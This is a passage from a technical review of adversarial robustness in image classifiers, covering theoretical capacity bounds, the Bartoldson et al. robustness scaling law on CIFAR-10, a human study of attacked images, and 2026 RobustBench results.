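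Unlike the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which limits how robust a classifier of any size can be with too few examples, this one limits what a network can do with too few parameters, however many examples it has. But it describes a worst case, in which each point of a grid can have an arbitrary label, whereas similar photographs usually belong to the same class. If the data lie on a surface with $k$ dimensions, $k$ replaces $d$ in the exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor. The required size can still be enormous, but it can be quite modest if $k$ is small. The results on CIFAR-10 can't refute the theorem, because its proof covers only networks with a robust error of about 10% or less, and no network in the dispute has come close to that.

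The next table sorts these results by the kind of condition they give. The last column ignores all constants and logarithms.

| Source | Parameters | Kind of condition | What it concerns | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | $nd$ | Necessary | Smoothly fitting noisy training labels | 154 million |
| Bubeck and Sellke | $n(d+1)$ | Sufficient, for well-spread points | Smoothly fitting training labels | 154 million |
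| Li and colleagues | $\sqrt{nd}$ | Necessary in the worst case | Robust accuracy on training images | 12,400 |
| Li and colleagues | $nd$ | Sufficient | Robust accuracy on training images | 154 million |
| Li and colleagues | Exponential in $d$ | Necessary in the worst case | Robust accuracy on new images | No usable figure |
| Li and colleagues | Exponential in $d$ | Sufficient | Robust accuracy on new images | No usable figure |

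The model size proven sufficient for robust accuracy on training images is more than 10,000 times the size proven necessary. For new images, which the dispute is about, the theorems give no usable number for either size.

Sufficient size also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks with 2,000 hidden units per layer on an artificial task with simple and more complex features. When the attack was strong enough that a robust classifier had to combine both kinds of features, adversarial training produced a trivial classifier with 50% accuracy, although the network was probably large enough to use both.

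Some experimental evidence supports the idea that robust classifiers are more complex. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that robustness to PGD and similar attacks tended to rise with the complexity of the function a network had learned, which is different from its parameter count. But simpler functions could be more robust to Pixle, an attack that uses only output scores. Gradient masking could also produce this difference between attacks, so the result is weak evidence that complexity itself improves robustness.

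### Whether width makes networks steeper

Wu and colleagues supported their claim about the instability of wide networks with a bound on the slope of the loss. Their starting point is sound. If the slope of the loss is limited everywhere in the allowed box around an image, so is the damage an attacker can do:

$$\max_{\hat x}\big[L(\theta,\hat x,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\sup_{x'}\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)\rVert_1,$$

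where $\hat x$ and $x'$ range over the box. They then proved that, for a fully connected ReLU network with $m$ units in each of $H$ layers, the Euclidean length of this gradient is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. They concluded that the local Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the width, and that this explains why wider networks are more vulnerable.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. A network that returns the same score for every image has a gradient of zero and satisfies the bound at any width. To show that wide networks are steeper, the proof would need a lower bound that also grows with width. The law of robustness provides a lower bound, but it shrinks as the number of parameters grows. Together, the two results allow a larger range of steepness in wide networks, though they apply to different kinds of networks.

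The upper bound also holds only very close to the network's random starting weights. The distance each layer's weights move plus the size of the perturbation must stay below a small constant divided by $H^6(\log m)^3$. For 34 layers, $H^6$ is about 1.5 billion, and both real training and real attacks far exceed the resulting limit.

The measurements by Wu and colleagues are better evidence than the theorem. They trained wide residual networks of different widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and recorded the largest loss gradient during the ten steps of each training attack. Wider networks generally had larger maximum gradients throughout training. On ImageNet, they found that a network twice as wide had higher clean accuracy but lower perturbation stability.

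So, at least under that recipe, the loss of a wider network does change more steeply near the training images. But the loss can change steeply without changing the predicted class, because it depends on the network's confidence as well as on where its decision boundary lies. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the TRADES weight for each width, the widest network had the highest robust accuracy, despite any extra steepness that came with its width.

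## What happens when model, data and compute grow together

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are large and train for a long time on many generated images. Someone with a fixed compute budget has to trade these off, because doubling the size of the network halves the number of training images it can process. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 238 training runs to find which split of a given budget produces the most robust network.

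### The price of a training run

Bartoldson and colleagues mostly kept the recipe of Wang and colleagues, which uses TRADES with a weight of 5 and ten PGD steps per image. They measured compute in forward passes through the network. Each PGD step requires a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels, which takes about as much compute, so ten steps are equivalent to 20 forward passes. A forward pass on the clean image adds 1, and the weight update adds 6 because the TRADES loss involves both the clean and the attacked image. The total is 27 per image, nine times the 3 required in ordinary training.

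For a wide residual network with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ training images, this comes to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7{,}822\,N D,$$

where FLOPs are single additions or multiplications. The usual formula for language models is $6ND$. Most of the difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image. On average, a weight in a WRN-70-16 takes part in about 145 multiplications and 145 additions per forward pass, and 27 × 290 is 7,830. A budget therefore fixes the product of $N$ and $D$ but leaves the split open.

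### Eight networks and seven sources of images

The eight networks ranged from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million. Three image generators supplied the training images. One of them, EDM, ran with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps, which gave seven sources in all. Their FIDs ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. Each run used 5 to 100 million images from one source, and the network saw nearly every image only once.

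Before these runs, Bartoldson and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates. They chose batches of 1,024 for up to 10 million images and 2,048 for more, with a lower learning rate for the larger datasets. This makes it less likely that bad settings distort the comparison between small and large datasets. They tested the networks with 40-step PGD, which needs much less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about 1 point higher.

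### The fitted law

Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+q)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $q$ is the FID of the training images, and the fitted constants are $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $\beta = 0.23$, $\gamma = 0.16$ and $\zeta = -0.28$. The size term, on the left, shrinks as the network grows, and the data term shrinks as the network processes more images. The last term is a floor that neither change can lower, and worse images raise it. Worse images also make the data term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

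Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants other than $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ to runs on the best source of images. They excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million images, because these underfitted, leaving 28 of 40 runs. They then fitted $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ to runs on three other sources, and the formula accurately predicted the loss on two sources not used in the fit.

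A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

The most robust network they trained, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.65. It is a good test of the fit because it has more parameters than any run used for it and processed five times as many images.

1. The size term is $6.69/(366\text{ million})^{0.24}$, or 0.059.
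2. The data term is $9.89 \times 2.65^{-0.28}/(500\text{ million})^{0.23}$, or 0.075.
3. The floor is $0.48 \times 2.65^{0.16}$, or 0.561.
4. The predicted loss is the sum, 0.695.
5. The predicted accuracy is $1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.695$, or 73.6%.

The predicted accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 72.6%. The network reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. An error of about 1 point is small for such an extrapolation, and rounding in the published constants could account for most of it.

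### Splitting a fixed budget

If a network grows by 1% and the number of images falls by 1% to keep compute fixed, the size term falls by $\alpha$ percent and the data term rises by $\beta$ percent. The best split between network size and data is where these changes cancel. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, the two terms should be about equal there.

The next table applies this rule to two networks from Wang and colleagues and two from Bartoldson and colleagues. "Images" counts every image the network processed, including repeats. For the WRN-82-8, it is the number of images that the WRN-70-16's budget would allow.

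| Network | Parameters | Images | Size term | Data term | Predicted, 40-step PGD | Measured, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 120 million | 0.102 | 0.103 | 67.9% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.107 | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 73.6% | 73.71% |

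The WRN-70-16 held the record in 2023, but its data term is 1.7 times its size term, so it was too large for the number of images it processed. The WRN-82-8 had the same training budget and less than a third of the parameters, and it was 0.9 points more robust. Only part of that gain comes from the better split between model size and data, because its training images were also slightly better and far more of them were distinct. According to the formula, the split and the image quality each account for about 0.3 points.

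Going from the WRN-82-8 to the WRN-94-16 added another 2.1 points but used about seven times as much computation. So most of the 3-point improvement on the 2023 record came from more computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues also calculate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. Training a smaller network for longer is therefore better if it will be used many times, since the half-size network takes half as much computation to run.

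Under the formula, parameters and images should grow at about the same rate as the compute budget increases, so a tenfold budget means roughly three times as many of each. But this depends on image quality. When Bartoldson and colleagues fitted each image source separately, using the lowest loss at each budget, the ideal network size grew as the 0.56 power of the budget for good images and the 0.73 power for the worst. With poor images, more of the compute should therefore go to a larger network, which fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that network size mattered most when the images were coloured blurs.

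Such exponents can be unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey of scaling laws, reports that a 2020 study of language models recommended increasing data more slowly than network size, while a 2022 study recommended increasing both at the same rate.

### The predicted ceiling

If network size and data grow without limit, the loss approaches a floor that depends on image quality. For perfect images, with an FID of 0, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. The paper's headline claim that robustness levels off near 90% comes from this figure. For the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, the floor is 0.561, which corresponds to an accuracy of only 83.7%.

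They also fitted a more complicated formula, in which extra images stop helping sooner if their quality is poor. Its floor for perfect images is a loss of 0.52, or 86.8%. The formulas disagree more about very large budgets. For $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute used for the WRN-94-16, the three methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 with good generated images. These losses correspond to a range of 79% to 88% on the same straight line. The highest percentage comes from the method that follows only the lowest loss at each budget and has no floor.

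All these ceilings are extrapolations. The main formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for even the largest network in the fit after 100 million images, and nobody knows whether the relationship between loss and accuracy stays linear down to a loss of 0.48.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024, even with unlimited perfect images. This estimate is fragile because human accuracy lies almost exactly at the ceiling, so a tiny change in the ceiling changes the required compute enormously. With the rounded constants, human accuracy is slightly above the ceiling, and no amount of compute would be enough. A smaller calculation also suggests that scaling alone is impractical, since doubling both the parameters and the images of the WRN-94-16 would quadruple its compute and add about 1.5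 points.

Compute can also go into running a network instead of training it. Two of the same researchers, with McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), studied this in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, using models that answer questions about images. Longer reasoning at test time made these models more robust mainly when they had already been adversarially trained. It added little otherwise, so it doesn't seem to be a substitute for adversarial training.

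### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. The threat model assumes that changing each pixel value by at most 8 leaves the subject of a photograph recognisable. To test this assumption, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. Each person chose one of the ten classes for every image, rated their confidence as low or high, and later did the same for the unattacked versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

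On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, and their accuracy was 25% lower than it was on the clean versions. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four classifiers (the three people and GPT-4) named its class correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In these, the attack had turned the subject into a recognisable animal or vehicle of another kind. In the rest, the subject had become too unclear to identify.

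The same thing can happen during training. After the ten-step training attack, one photograph of a horse looked like something between a horse and a dog, but the network was still trained to classify it as a horse.

Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the WRN-94-16's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. An increase was expected, because the network had misclassified every image removed. Nobody checked the images it had classified correctly, some of which may also be invalid. Attacks on a different network would produce different images, so this list of exclusions isn't a general correction to the benchmark.

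The close agreement between 90.46% for people and 89.8% for the formula may be partly luck. The human figure comes from attacks aimed at one network, not at people, and the formula's figure changes by several points depending on the fitting method. Three colleagues are also a very small sample. Still, images in which people and the network see the same wrong animal are hard to dismiss. They account for some of the error that a larger network, more data or better settings could never remove. But the invalid images make up only 7.3 of the 26.3 points of error, and the other 19 come from images that people could still recognise.

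### The best results on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The WRN-94-16 still led RobustBench in April 2026 when networks were ranked by the best known attack on each. The larger vision transformer, ViT-L/2 (2025), appears to have the highest published robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training, but it is not listed on RobustBench. All figures below use the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Kind | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Year |
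|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 | Single network | 302 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | – | 2025 |
| WRN-94-16 | Single network | 366 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | Added component | 366 million | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2024 |
| WRN-82-8 | Single network | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% | 2024 |
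| Redesigned WRN-70-16 | Single network | 267 million | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% | 2023 |
| MixedNUTS | Ensemble | – | 50 million | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% | 2024 |
| Adaptive smoothing | Ensemble | – | 50 million | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% | 2024 |

MeanSparse's lead under AutoAttack disappears under an adaptive attack. The two ensembles each combine a robust WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152 to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. An adaptive attack also lowered the MixedNUTS result slightly. ViT-L/2 now beats both ensembles on clean and robust accuracy without a second network.

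The transformer's small lead over the WRN-94-16 is based on one trained network. Wu, Song and colleagues reported the 74.97% figure themselves, and RobustBench doesn't yet list an independent evaluation. Their CIFAR-100 results make the lead more believable, since their transformer reached 44.07% there, compared with 42.66% for the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table.

### Whether the formula predicts later networks

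The transformers are a harder test for the scaling law, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it only to wide residual networks. The predictions below use the same constants and an FID of 1.82 for the images that Wu, Song and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues. One epoch is 50,000 images.

| Network | Epochs | Predicted, 40-step PGD | Measured, AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
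| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 69.0% | 71.31% | +2.3 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 70.8% | 72.52% | +1.7 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 70.6% | 72.17% | +1.5 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 73.1% | 74.97% | +1.9 |

The formula always predicts too low an accuracy, by 1.5 to 2.3 points even before allowing for AutoAttack being stronger than PGD. Part of this gap arises because ViT-B/2 does about 1.8 times as much computation per parameter as a WRN-70-16. A wide residual network that did the same computation per image as ViT-B/2 would have about 150 million parameters. The formula predicts 69.8% accuracy for that network after 2,000 epochs, which reduces the gap from 2.3 to 1.5 points. The transformers were also trained with a lower TRADES weight and a different optimiser.

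Longer training helped about as much as the formula predicts. Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added 2.8 points, compared with a predicted 2.5. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added 1.2 points, compared with a predicted 1.8. The larger transformer's advantage at 2,000 epochs was only 0.9 points, compared with a predicted 1.6. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a longer run will help, but its constants and ceiling are specific to one family of networks, and a better architecture could have a higher ceiling.

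### Whether it separates capacity from data

In theory, the formula can be used to settle the dispute for any given network. The WRN-94-16's predicted accuracy is 26.4 points below 100%. The size term accounts for 4.4 of those points, the data term for 5.6, the imperfect quality of the generated images for 6.1, and the part of the floor that would remain with perfect images for 10.2. By this breakdown, neither capacity nor data is the only limit, though data matters more than capacity when image quality is counted as part of it.

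But $D$ reflects both the amount of data and the length of training. The networks in the fit trained on almost every image only once, so a run on twice as many images was also twice as long. The formula therefore doesn't separate the effect of new images from the effect of more updates.

Other results suggest that longer training accounts for much of the improvement once there are plenty of images. ViT-L/2 was trained on each of its 50 million generated images about eight times over 10,000 epochs, and still gained slightly more than the formula would predict if every image had been new. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 also gained more from a longer run than from extra images. But with only the 50,000 original images, longer training lowers robust accuracy through robust overfitting. The formula doesn't cover that case, which was the situation in 2017.

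Adding the size and data terms also assumes that the benefit of a larger network doesn't depend on the number of images. The runs that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit contradict this, since the smallest network did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts. The WRN-28-10 may show the same effect, since it trails the WRN-70-16 by 3.4 points but was predicted to trail by only 2.6. A small network seems to run out of capacity when there is a lot of data, as Wang and colleagues suspected. But including the omitted runs barely changed the fitted constants, and the WRN-82-8, which had only 79 million parameters and was trained on hundreds of millions of images, did slightly better than predicted.

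Every network in the fit used a TRADES weight of 5. Wu, Chen and colleagues had found that wide networks do best with larger weights than narrow ones, so a fixed weight may understate the benefit of larger networks. However, their grids used only CIFAR-10, and nobody has repeated the scaling study with a separate weight for each network size.

### Beyond CIFAR-10

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a model with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and one with ten times as many parameters had a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models also tend to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to 0.5 points and the effect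 of size to 12.5. This appears to favour capacity, but the attacks were visible changes such as overlaid shapes and altered colours, with no limit on pixel values and no use of gradients. The models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies text classifiers, but it is closer to the CIFAR-10 question because it uses adversarial training. It reports that larger models needed less adversarial training, relative to the compute used in their original training, to bring a strong attack's success rate below 10%. When the training attack was too weak, no model of any size reached that target, much as extra width did not make FGSM training work in 2017.
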